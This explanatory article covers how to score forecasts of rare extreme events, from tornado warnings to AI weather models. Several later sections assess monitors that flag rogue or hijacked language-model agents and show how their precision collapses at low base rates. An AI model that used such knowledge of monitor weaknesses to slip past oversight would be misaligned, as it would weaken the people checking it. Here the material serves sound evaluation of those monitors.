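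- If the agency scores only hours with at least 20 mm of rain, the new system's operators should always forecast what they would expect if heavy rain were certain.
- If it scores hours when either forecast is at least 20 mm, they can forecast exactly 20 mm to bring an hour into the comparison when they expect to win it.
- If it scores only hours when the old system's forecast is at least 20 mm, the old system's operators can cap their forecasts at 19.9 mm and avoid any comparison.

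Taggart's alternative scores every hour but splits the squared error into a part below a threshold a and a part above it. For a forecast x of the mean and an outcome y, the part above the threshold is

- (x − y)² if both are above a
- (y − a)² if only the outcome is above a
- (x − a)² + 2(x − a)(a − y) if only the forecast is above a
- 0 if both are below a.

With a threshold of 20 mm, a forecast of 15 mm followed by 25 mm of rain receives a penalty of 25, while a forecast of 25 mm followed by 15 mm receives 75. The full squared error is 100 in both cases, and the remainder is assigned to the part of the score below the threshold. The asymmetry is necessary because if the agency instead raised any value below 20 mm to 20 mm and then squared the difference, as in the second form of the threshold-weighted CRPS, forecasters would do best by overstating the mean.

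The method is of little use for very rare disasters. In the example with forecasters A, B and C, the true mean severity is 0.1, far below the threshold of 5, so forecasts of 0.1 and 0 get the same score every week. Taggart derives similar scores for quantiles, but they help only if the quantile is extreme enough to capture the disasters.

A forecaster might instead state a tail average, for example over the worst 10% of cases. No score makes the true tail average the best report in every situation. To see why, take two populations:

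- In one, severity is always 1, so the average of the worst 10% is 1.
- In the other, severity is 10 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise, so the average of the worst 10% is 0.01 × 10 / 0.1 = 1.

If a suitable score existed, reporting 1 would minimise the expected penalty in both populations. It would also do so in an equal mixture of the two, because the expected penalty there is the average of the separate expected penalties. But in the mixture, 0.5% of cases have severity 10 and the rest of the worst 10% have severity 1, so the tail average is (0.005 × 10 + 0.095 × 1) / 0.1 = 1.45.

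Fissler and Ziegel proved in 2016 that the problem disappears if the forecaster also states the quantile at which the tail begins, a result that Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, summarise. For a tail average that is known to be positive, one suitable joint score is

score = ln(m) + [q + max(y − q, 0)/α] / m

where q is the stated quantile, m the stated tail average, α the worst fraction and y the outcome. For any fixed m, the expected value of the square bracket is lowest when q is the true quantile, and it then equals the true tail average. The whole score is then lowest when m equals that average. In the population with occasional disasters, where α is 0.1 and the true quantile is 0, reporting a tail average of 1 gives an expected score of 1. Reporting 0.5 gives 1.31 and reporting 2 gives 1.19.

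### Tails that no score can reliably separate

The tail index is harder to score than the tail average. A mixture of two populations has the heavier of their two tails, however small the heavier-tailed share is. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that this property prevents any score from making the true tail index the best report. Under mild conditions, asking for any finite number of additional quantities does not help.

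Asking for the whole distribution doesn't fully solve the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb also proved that for any proper scoring rule and almost any true distribution, some forecasts with the wrong tail index have an expected score as close as you like to the best possible one. They construct such a forecast by mixing a small share λ of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true one. The mixture has the heavier tail index however small λ is, but the expected penalty rises by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a constant.

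For example, suppose severity has an exponential tail with a mean of 1. A forecaster who reports this distribution has an expected CRPS of 0.5. Another forecaster mixes in one part in 1,000 of a generalized Pareto distribution with σ = 1 and ξ = 0.5. This raises the forecast probability of a severity above 20 from about 1 in 485 million to 1 in 121,000, a factor of 4,000, but raises the expected CRPS only from 0.5 to 0.50000006. The gap is the same for the more dangerous mistake of forecasting the exponential tail when the heavy-tailed mixture is true. By the calculation used for A and B, detecting that mistake with the CRPS would take about 70 million cases.

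A strictly proper score still gives the true distribution the best expected value, but the margin can be far too small to measure. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that people often care less about the tail index than about a high quantile or a tail average, and forecasts of those are easier to score.

### Tail calibration

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, proved that this result still holds when several proper scores are combined. They propose checking *calibration*, which means that events happen as often as forecast, with a separate check above a high threshold t.

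One check concerns how often severe outcomes occur:

occurrence ratio = number of outcomes above t / sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t

If a year of forecasts adds up to 20 expected exceedances and 30 happen, the ratio is 1.5 and the forecasts were too low. The other check concerns how severe the exceedances are. For every outcome y above the threshold, the evaluator calculates

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

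This is the forecast probability that an exceedance would be milder than the one that happened. If the forecasts are right, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, outcomes fall at the severe end of the forecasts too often, so the forecast tail is too light.

Forecasts need to pass both checks. A forecaster who halves every probability above the threshold passes the severity check, because the shape of the tail is unchanged, but gets an occurrence ratio of 2. A forecaster can also predict the right number of exceedances but misjudge their severity.

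In the heavy-tailed example, the occurrence ratio reveals the mistake much sooner than the CRPS. If severities actually follow the mixture but the forecaster predicts an exponential tail, 200,000 cases have about an 80% chance of including a severity above 20, while the forecaster would expect 0.0004 such cases. But the evaluator must have chosen a threshold near 20 and must still wait for an outcome above it.

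Allen and colleagues applied the checks to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 places in central Europe. They compared a European weather centre's original forecasts with three adjusted versions. One used a logistic distribution, which has a light tail, and another used a generalized extreme value distribution. The logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better. Both were well calibrated overall, but the logistic version badly underestimated heavy rain, so anyone choosing between them on the usual scores alone would have picked the one with the worse tail.

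The better version did worse in formal tests than in the plots. Allen and colleagues tested the occurrence ratio with a binomial test and the evenness of the severity values with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and expected distributions.

| Threshold | p-value, occurrence | p-value, severity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
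| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

At the usual 5% level, the extreme value version fails one of the two tests at every threshold. The other three sets of forecasts do far worse, with p-values of practically zero on both tests at 10 and 15 mm. The tests assume independent cases, but one storm can drench many stations, so the true p-values are probably higher.

The amount of data needed depends on the number of exceedances. Detecting an occurrence ratio of 2 with 80% power takes roughly a dozen expected exceedances, and detecting a ratio of 1.2 takes about 200. With 30 exceedances, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects only gaps of about 0.24 or more, so it has roughly an even chance of catching a forecaster who predicts half the true average excess over the threshold. If one case in 100,000 exceeds the threshold, collecting 30 exceedances takes three million cases.

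A forecast can pass the checks without being useful. For example, a forecaster who issues the same long-run distribution every day passes them without identifying which days are dangerous. Allen and colleagues suggest grouping the cases by what was known beforehand and repeating the checks within each group.

### Forecasts by language models and about them

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) used the CRPS to score 28 language models' forecasts of quantities such as the size of a treasury in games of an open-source strategy game. Each forecast gave five quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. At the longest forecast range, more capable models had worse CRPS values, with a rank correlation of −0.42 between capability and accuracy. On yes/no questions about the same games, more capable models had better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.45.

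The main cause was the models' forecasts of the 90th percentile. More capable models extended growth trends further upwards, and the penalty was large when growth reversed. The pattern also appeared in simulated epidemics, but not in a control series with steady growth followed by a similar crash. In 1,339 measles seasons from US states before the vaccine, the more capable models' high 90th percentiles matched the severe peaks better but were much too high in ordinary seasons. A judge who looked only at the severe seasons might therefore have preferred these models, as in the forecaster's dilemma.

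The result is a good argument against using a single yes/no threshold. It is weaker evidence about rare extremes, because forecasts that stop at the 90th percentile give almost no information about one-in-1,000 outcomes. The correlation of −0.42 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02.

A few benchmarks of language-model forecasting use relatives of the threshold-weighted CRPS. *Context is Key* (2024) tests forecasts that depend on written background information, using a score that *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) describes as a scaled variant of the threshold-weighted CRPS. But the extra weight goes to the time steps that the background information describes, not to severe values. The evaluation also caps each score at 5 so that isolated catastrophic failures can't dominate the average. The cap may be sensible for comparing general forecasting ability, but an evaluator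 of rare disasters needs the opposite. A cap can also make a proper score improper, because errors beyond it add no further penalty.

There appear to be no published studies that use the threshold-weighted CRPS or tail calibration on forecasts of how severe a language model's own failures will be. The following procedure is a construction from the methods in this section:

1. Choose a severity scale, a threshold and a unit of forecasting, such as one product for one week.
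2. Before each week, state a probability distribution for the most severe incident. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, by contrast, gave a single rate for each behaviour.
3. Afterwards, record the severity for every week, including the quiet ones.
4. Compare the average threshold-weighted CRPS with that of a simple alternative, such as last year's distribution.
5. Once enough severe incidents have happened, check the occurrence ratio and the severity values.

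The CRPS, like a tail average, needs a severity scale with meaningful distances between levels, because it multiplies each squared error by a range of severities.

The bigger obstacle is the number of cases. A company with disasters in 1% of weeks would need about 3,100 weekly forecasts, or 60 years, to tell A from B. Sixty products would supply as many forecasts in one year, but if they all use the same model, one fault could cause incidents in all of them in the same week, and the effective sample size would be much smaller.

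A monitoring model that forecasts the severity of each conversation could supply millions of cases, but a grader would have to determine what happened in each one. With the grader from the earlier example, nearly all the conversations recorded as severe would be false alarms. A proper score rewards accurate forecasts of whatever the company records, so the monitor would score best by predicting the grader's false alarms, unless people first checked the flagged conversations.

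A chat assistant's ordinary answers contain no forecast to score, but an evaluator could still apply the formula by treating the severity scores of 1,000 answers as the forecast and zero harm as the outcome. With a threshold of 5, an assistant whose answers have severity 10 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise would score 5 × 0.01² = 0.0005. If the severe answers became ten times as common, the score would be a hundred times as high, because the formula squares the exceedance probability. Squaring makes sense for a forecast error but not for an amount of harm.

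## Judging yes-or-no warnings of rare events

Many warnings don't state a probability for a proper scoring rule to score. A weather service either issues a tornado warning or doesn't, and a monitoring model either flags a conversation or lets it through. Meteorologists have argued about how to judge such warnings since 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of three months of tornado forecasts.

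### Finley's tornadoes

Finley forecast twice a day whether each of 18 American districts would have a tornado. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results into one table.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of forecasts that were correct, which comes to 96.6% overall. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Nearly all the forecasts were correct predictions of no tornado, so the percentage correct is a poor measure of how well Finley forecast tornadoes.

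Other measures put more weight on the rare event. The definitions below use a for the number of hits, b for false alarms, c for misses and d for correct negatives.

| Measure | Formula | Finley |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | a/(a + c) | 28/51 = 55% |
| False alarm rate, F | b/(b + d) | 72/2,752 = 2.6% |
| False alarm ratio | b/(a + b) | 72/100 = 72% |
| Critical success index (CSI) | a/(a + b + c) | 28/123 = 0.23 |
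| Frequency bias | (a + b)/(a + c) | 100/51 = 1.96 |

The false alarm rate is easily confused with the false alarm ratio. The rate is the share of quiet periods that had a warning, and the ratio is the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Finley's false alarm rate was low, but most of the warnings were wrong, like most of the grader's flags in the earlier example. The hit rate is the same measure as the grader's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate is the same as its false-positive rate. AI evaluators also call the hit rate *recall*, and they call the share of warnings that were right *precision*, which was 28% for Finley.

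Finley's 100 tornado forecasts had 28 hits, whereas 100 forecasts issued at random would have had 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 hits on average.

### Why scores shrink as events become rarer

Suppose a weather service judges its forecasts of at least 5 mm of rain, then its forecasts of at least 20 mm. A hit at the higher level requires both the forecast and the rain gauge to reach 20 mm, so hits usually decrease faster than misses and false alarms. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, worked out how this affects the standard measures. As events become rarer, the percentage correct tends to 100%, while the hit rate, the CSI and several common skill scores tend to zero, for good and bad forecasting systems alike. The only exception is a system whose hit rate stays above zero however rare the event. They said nobody had documented such a system in meteorology.

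They tested this on 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. The hit rate fell roughly in proportion to p^0.21, where p is the base rate. The next table assumes a hit rate of exactly p^0.2 and as many warnings as events. Its last column is the extremal dependence index, explained in the next part.

| Base rate | Hit rate | Correct | CSI | EDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 63% | 92.6% | 0.46 | 0.75 |
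| 1 in 100 | 40% | 98.8% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% | 99.98% | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 1 million | 6% | 99.9998% | 0.03 | 0.67 |

As an event gets rarer, forecasts of it score higher on percentage correct and much lower on the CSI. Neither score is therefore a fair way to compare forecasts of tornadoes with forecasts of ordinary rain.

### Extremal dependence measures

Stephenson and colleagues proposed measuring how quickly the hit rate falls. Their *extreme dependency score* is

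EDS = 2 ln p / ln(H × p) − 1

It is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for random ones. At Eskdalemuir it settled at about 0.65 for the Met Office's forecasts and 0.35 for simply repeating the previous six hours' rain. But the formula leaves out false alarms, so a forecaster who always warns has a hit rate of 1 and gets a perfect score. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, replaced it with two measures that use both the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

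EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H)

SEDI = ln[F(1 − H) / (H(1 − F))] / ln[F × H × (1 − F) × (1 − H)]

For Finley's tornado forecasts, ln F is −3.643 and ln H is −0.600, so the *extremal dependence index* (EDI) is 3.044/4.243 = 0.72. The *symmetric extremal dependence index* (SEDI) also uses ln(1 − F) = −0.027 and ln(1 − H) = −0.796, and comes to 3.814/5.066 = 0.75. The extra terms keep SEDI the same if someone swaps the labels "tornado" and "no tornado". As events become rarer, these terms matter less and both measures approach the same limit.

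Both are *base-rate independent*, meaning they depend only on H and F. If a stormy year brings three times as many events but the forecaster catches the same share of them and raises false alarms in the same share of quiet periods, EDI and SEDI don't change. In one such example from Ferro and Stephenson, EDI stays at 0.67, while the older score drops from 0.59 to 0.34.

The values for Finley come from forecasts that were not recalibrated. Ferro and Stephenson say forecasters should first move the warning threshold until there are as many warnings as events, because otherwise the limit may reflect changes in the frequency bias instead of how well the forecasts pick out extremes. Finley warned about twice as often as tornadoes occurred, but his forecasts were only yes or no, so there is no threshold to move. With only 51 tornadoes, the 95% interval for the EDI runs from about 0.62 to 0.82 if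 every forecast was independent, and it is probably wider because neighbouring districts share their weather.

Both scores are also unreliable on very small samples. SEDI is undefined if any of the four cells is zero, and EDI equals 1 whenever there are hits and no misses, regardless of the number of false alarms. The limiting value also describes only how fast the hit rate falls as events become rarer. If one system always catches half as many events as another, the two approach the same limit, even though the difference matters to people who rely on the warnings.

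Meteorologists still use these measures, usually with others. *PARDIG* (2026), a system that estimates rainfall from satellite observations, has a SEDI above 0.55 at thresholds up to 25 mm an hour, and its developers report the frequency bias separately. The frequency bias is worth reporting with the CSI too. In *A Free Knob*, Munim, Saiem and colleagues (2026) recalibrated a published system for forecasting extreme events and the simpler model it builds on. Recalibration alone removed 88% to 106% of the system's apparent CSI advantage over the simpler model, so most or all of that advantage had come from the amounts it forecast rather than from placing extreme events more accurately.

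### When a warning is worth its cost

None of these measures includes what a warning costs or what it saves. In the *cost-loss model*, acting on a warning costs C and prevents a loss of L if the event happens. Without action, the expected loss is p × L, where p is now the probability of the event on that occasion. Acting is therefore worthwhile when

p > C/L

If moving equipment to safety costs $1,000 and would save $20,000 in a flood, the owner should move it whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 5%. L includes only the loss that action can avoid, because damage that would happen anyway doesn't affect the decision.

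Let C be the cost of acting and L the loss that acting would avoid. Someone who acted on all of Finley's warnings would have paid 100C and lost 23L. Never acting would have cost 51L, and acting every time would have cost 2,803C. Following the warnings was therefore the cheapest policy when L was between about 3.6 and 118 times C. Ignoring them was cheaper below that range, and acting every time was cheaper above it.

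The model also shows what ratio of C to L other scores imply. The percentage correct treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which is true only if L is twice C. That ratio is outside the range where Finley's forecasts were useful, so never warning scored higher.

Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, argue that the Peirce score, H − F, is the only published skill score adequate for rare and severe events. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed it in response to Finley. Ebert and Milne want a score to correct for lucky hits, to measure how well the forecasts matched the events while taking the events as fixed, and to treat misses as worse than false alarms. They compare two forecasters who each have 5 hits and 500 correct negatives. The first has 5 false alarms and 1 miss, and the second has 1 false alarm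 and 5 misses. Both have a CSI of 0.45, but the first has a Peirce score of 0.82 and the second has 0.50.

That ordering seems right for avalanches, the hazard Ebert and Milne have in mind. But the Peirce score weights a miss relative to a false alarm by the base rate alone, regardless of the consequences of either. In Finley's table, one miss lowers the score as much as 54 false alarms. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it lowers the score as much as 9,999 false alarms. An evaluator who can estimate the actual consequences should weight the errors by those instead.

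### Warnings with several levels

Weather services often choose a warning level from a risk matrix, a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, found that such a matrix can give perverse results if its severity categories don't overlap. Suppose the service ignores any probability below 10%. A forecast with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain then produces no warning, although the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%. A forecast with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse does produce one. Taggart and Wilke fix this by defining the categories as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme".

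They also give a score for the resulting warnings. Their example is a flood service for an invented town. The residents decide how much each river height matters and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm at that height. The second decision sets the probability at which the service should warn.

| River height | Warning | Issue if probability is at least | Weight | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
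| Over 3 m | Yellow | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Over 4 m | Orange | 25% | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Over 6 m | Red | 20% | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The penalty for a false alarm is the weight times the probability threshold, and the penalty for a miss is the weight times one minus the threshold. The *warning score* adds up the penalties at all three heights. Suppose a forecaster puts the three probabilities at 60%, 30% and 10%, and issues an orange warning. The score is 0.75 if the river reaches 3.5 m and 8 if it reaches 6.5 m. A red warning would have scored 2.75 and 0 in these cases. With a 10% chance of passing 6 m, going up to red adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the expected penalty, while staying at orange adds 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. Orange, the warning that matches the forecaster's probabilities, therefore has the lower expected penalty. The fuller *risk matrix score* adds up the penalties for every combination of height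 and probability threshold, including those that don't affect the colour. Multiplying severity by likelihood, which is common in risk management, doesn't reward honest forecasts in this way.

Taggart and Wilke tested the warning score on imaginary forecasters of dangerous heat over a million simulated days. A well-informed forecaster who followed the thresholds scored 0.033. Forecasters with the same information who warned too readily or too reluctantly scored 0.035. A forecaster who knew only the seasonal pattern scored 0.098, and one who never warned scored 0.227. In this test, at least, the quality of a forecaster's information affected the score far more than a slightly misplaced threshold did.

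The method would also suit an AI monitor with several possible responses, such as logging a conversation, sending it to a reviewer or shutting down an agent. A developer would have to replace river heights with severity scores and agree on how heavily to penalize each kind of mistake. Nobody appears to have published a test of this use.

### Flagging one rogue run in 10,000

*StepShield* (2026) tests detectors of rogue agents. The best detector, a language model acting as a judge, catches 95.4% of rogue runs (its hit rate) and wrongly flags 5.6% of the others (its false alarm rate). About 60% of its flags are right in the test set, where 8.1% of the runs are rogue. If a company used it on a million runs of which only 1 in 10,000 was rogue, and both rates stayed the same, it would catch about 95 of the 100 rogue runs and wrongly flag about 56,000 others, so only about 0.2% of its flags would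 be right.

| | Rogue | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 55,994 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 943,906 |

About 588 flags now lead to one rogue run. The other measures react to the change in very different ways.

| Measure | 8.1% rogue | 1 in 10,000 rogue |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| Correct if the detector never flags | 91.9% | 99.99% |
| Precision | 60% | 0.17% |
| CSI | 0.58 | 0.0017 |
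| Peirce score | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| EDI | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Flags per rogue run | 1.6 | 561 |

The EDI is excellent in both columns because H and F are the same. This base-rate independence helps in judging the detector but not in planning the reviewers' work. The last row also shows far more warnings than events, which violates Ferro and Stephenson's condition that the two be equally numerous. To meet it, the company would have to raise the threshold until the detector flagged about 100 runs, and the two published rates aren't enough to work out how many rogue runs it would still catch.

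The detector may still be worth using at a precision of 0.17%. Under the cost-loss model, reviewing its flags is worthwhile if stopping a rogue run is worth more than 588 reviews. At five minutes each, those reviews take 49 hours, which is justified if the run would have destroyed a company's records but not if it would have misnamed a file.

The cost-loss threshold applies to real probabilities, and a classifier's raw score may not be one. Suppose a classifier was trained on equal numbers of rogue and normal runs, and correctly gives a run a 90% chance of being rogue in that mix, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 in 10,000 runs is rogue, the odds fall to 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%.

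### What AUC leaves out

Many evaluations report the *AUC*, or AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Like the EDI, it does not depend on the base rate, but it gives thresholds that nobody would use the same weight as those people would use.

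Two hypothetical detectors each have an AUC of 0.95. The first scores 90% of dangerous cases above every harmless case and scores the other 10% no better than chance. The second scores every dangerous case above exactly 95% of the harmless ones. In a million cases with 100 dangerous ones, the first detector can catch 90 without a false alarm, while the second can't catch any until it has flagged about 50,000 harmless cases.

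In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested systems that read a record of an agent's actions and judge whether planted instructions have taken it over. One language-model monitor had a higher AUC than a simple statistical detector (0.856 against 0.830), but when 2% of sessions were attacks, its average precision across thresholds was lower (0.089 against 0.152). Another detector had an AUC of 0.879, but at the threshold set in training, its precision was 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks and 0.4% when 0.1% were.

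They calculated these figures with a formula that works for any assumed base rate π:

precision = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

The formula assumes that H and F stay the same in use, but they may not. The detector with a precision of 7.6% would have reached 11.7% if all the harmless sessions had been ordinary, and 3.9% if all had been chosen to look suspicious. Another detector's false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74% when the researchers hid the names of all the tools it had seen in training. A precision figure therefore needs a description of the harmless cases as well as a base rate.

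### Low false alarm rates in recent evaluations

In the eleven earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. More recently, *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, reported precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors meant to predict an agent's misconduct, also recalculates precision for the base rates expected in use.

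*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports the hit rate of detectors for planted instructions at a 1% false alarm rate, because a detector in use processes far more harmless text than harmful text. The researchers chose each threshold on the same harmless texts they used for the evaluation. They acknowledge that this favours the detectors, since a company would have to choose the threshold in advance.

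A false alarm rate of 1% is far too high for an event with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, because even a detector that caught every dangerous case would be wrong in 99% of its flags. For half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate has to be about 1 in 10,000 too. By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about 30,000 harmless cases without a single flag to show that the rate is no higher than that. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors caught 76% of the attacks and flagged none of 825 harmless sessions. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that result is only enough to show that at least about 2% of its flags would be right. Mislabeled cases make the false alarm rate harder to measure, because if a grader labels a harmful case as harmless, a correct flag counts as a false alarm.

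### Predicting that an agent will fail

A monitor can also warn that an agent is about to fail at an ordinary task, so that the operator can stop it and save money. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on coding agents by replaying finished runs. Failures were common, at 23% to 28% of runs on one benchmark, so a low base rate was not the difficulty. The result depended on cost, measured as total spending on the agent and the monitor divided by the number of tasks the agent still solved.

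On one set of runs, Claude Opus 5 was the best monitor at telling failing runs from successful ones, with an AUC of 0.75. It stopped 32% of the failures and only 4% of the successes. But its checks cost $127, more than they saved, and the cost per solved task rose by 35%. The researchers' own small monitor, with an AUC of 0.56, stopped none of those runs and left that cost practically unchanged. On runs by a different agent, the small monitor lowered the cost by 4.5%, while all three larger monitors raised it.

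Liang and colleagues set every threshold to stop at most 5% of successful runs in a calibration set. On a harder benchmark, their monitor stopped 28% of one agent's successful runs. The cost per solved task still fell by 24%, because failed runs on that benchmark were expensive. But an operator who needed the finished work more than the savings would have lost over a quarter of that work.

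## AI weather models tested on extreme weather

Conventional weather models simulate the physics of the atmosphere, while AI models learn from decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and repeat that step to forecast further into the future. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces the leading physics-based forecast, called HRES. By 2023, several AI models had matched or surpassed HRES on average error up to ten days ahead, and researchers then tested AI models on extreme weather.

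### Why the early models weakened storms

Developers trained most early AI weather models to minimise mean squared error. When a storm's position is uncertain, this rewards forecasting a weak storm spread over all the likely places. For example, if a storm will raise the wind by 20 metres per second at one of two towns, with equal probability, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is a rise of 10 metres per second at both.

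| Forecast | Squared error if the storm hits A | If it hits B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full storm at A | 0 | 800 | 400 |
| No storm | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Half-strength storm at both | 200 | 200 | 200 |

A forecast that puts a full storm in the wrong town has twice the error of a forecast with no storm, because it misses the real storm and also predicts a false one. Meteorologists call this the *double penalty*. If a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, forecasting a half-strength storm in both gets the best average score, even though neither town will get a half-strength storm.

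Small features suffer most. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives the error for a misplaced wave of height A, which can be written as

mean squared error = A² × [1 − cos(2π × displacement / wavelength)]

If a forecast leaves out a wave of amplitude A, the mean squared error is A²/2. If it includes a wave with a 200 km wavelength but puts it 50 km from its true position, the error is A², twice as large. The same displacement of a wave with an 8,000 km wavelength gives an error less than a thousandth of A².

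Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive how much smoothing is optimal. If the real weather has a standard deviation of 1, the forecast has a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between them is ρ, then

mean squared error = σ² + 1 − 2σρ = (σ − 1)² + 2σ(1 − ρ)

This is lowest when σ equals ρ, so with a correlation of 0.6 the best forecast varies only 60% as much as the weather. The last term causes this, because a model can reduce it by reducing σ. Subich and colleagues removed that incentive by replacing the σ in that term with the larger of σ² and 1, and applied the new formula separately at each spatial scale. After about 26 GPU-days of further training, Google DeepMind's GraphCast could realistically reproduce scales down to 160 km, compared with 1,250 km before. Its forecasts of cyclone strength and extreme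 winds also improved, so the training objective caused much of the weakness.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with the AI models GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather. For each land location and calendar month, they took the records from 1979 to 2017, roughly the AI models' training period, and looked for later weather that broke them. In 2020 they found 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind. Neighbouring locations often broke records in the same event, so the number of independent events was far smaller.

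Over all cases, the AI models generally had lower errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. On record-breaking events, HRES had lower errors than all three AI models at almost every forecast range. The AI models also forecast too few records, and the further a temperature exceeded the old heat record, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme values in the training data.

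Selecting these cases by outcome creates the forecaster's dilemma, because the test does not penalize a model for predicting records that never occur. The underestimate could also grow without a cap, so its growth is not clear evidence of one. In the formula above, a forecast with the optimal σ of ρ averages ρ² times the actual outcome. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls short on average by 0.57 for an outcome of 3 and by 0.95 for an outcome of 5.

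Zhang and colleagues added two checks to address this dilemma. In the first, they compared errors only where HRES and GraphCast had both forecast a record, and HRES still did better. But this leaves out every false alarm that HRES raised alone. The second check is stronger because it counts all false alarms. At any given hit rate, a larger share of HRES's forecast records came true than of GraphCast's. This comparison is least reliable for wind, because they checked each model against its own reference data, and the HRES data contained about six times as many wind records, which by itself raises the share of forecast records that come true. For heat, the two datasets contained similar numbers of records.

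Zhang also co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert et al., 2026), a later study that scored forecasts for 2022 from HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora in several ways. Its published rates imply the following numbers for every 100 cases of record heat.

| Model | Records forecast correctly | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
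| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

When Biegert and colleagues scored only record-breaking cases, HRES was generally best, as in the earlier study. They then used Taggart's version of the squared error, which covers every case but counts only the part of the error beyond the threshold. On that score, HRES was much worse than all three AI models at longer ranges. Neither score is neutral, because the first excludes false alarms and the second penalizes them three times as heavily as equally large misses.

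Apart from calibration errors, the four models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about records, with Pangu-Weather a little behind. Most of the difference was in how readily each model forecast a record. Under the cost-loss model, the better choice of forecast depends on the user. HRES gives 114 more warnings than Aurora and 26 more hits, so someone who acts on every forecast record is better off with HRES if acting prevents a loss of more than about four times its cost.

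*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated each model's forecasts before scoring them and found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative about extremes in most settings. A weather service that can recalibrate its forecasts therefore has less reason to prefer HRES than the raw errors on record-breaking weather suggest.

### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

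A controlled experiment is a better test for a cap. For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained 25 copies of the AI model FourCastNet, five on each of five versions of the training data. One version was complete. Another left out every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed cyclones of roughly Category 3 and above. A third, as a control, left out the same amount of data but kept the strong cyclones.

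The test used 20 Category 5 cyclones, defined by a central pressure below 970 hectopascals. The models trained on the full data and the control data forecast the deepening fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The forecasts from models trained without strong cyclones barely went below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any tropical cyclone in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. Yet all three kinds of model had similar average errors for global and tropical weather, and they forecast the storms' paths about equally well.

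Sun and colleagues also chose their test cases by outcome, so a model that always predicted Category 5 would have passed the test. This only slightly weakens their conclusion, because none of the models did that. They tested all the models on the same storms, and the control models did much better without overpredicting intensity.

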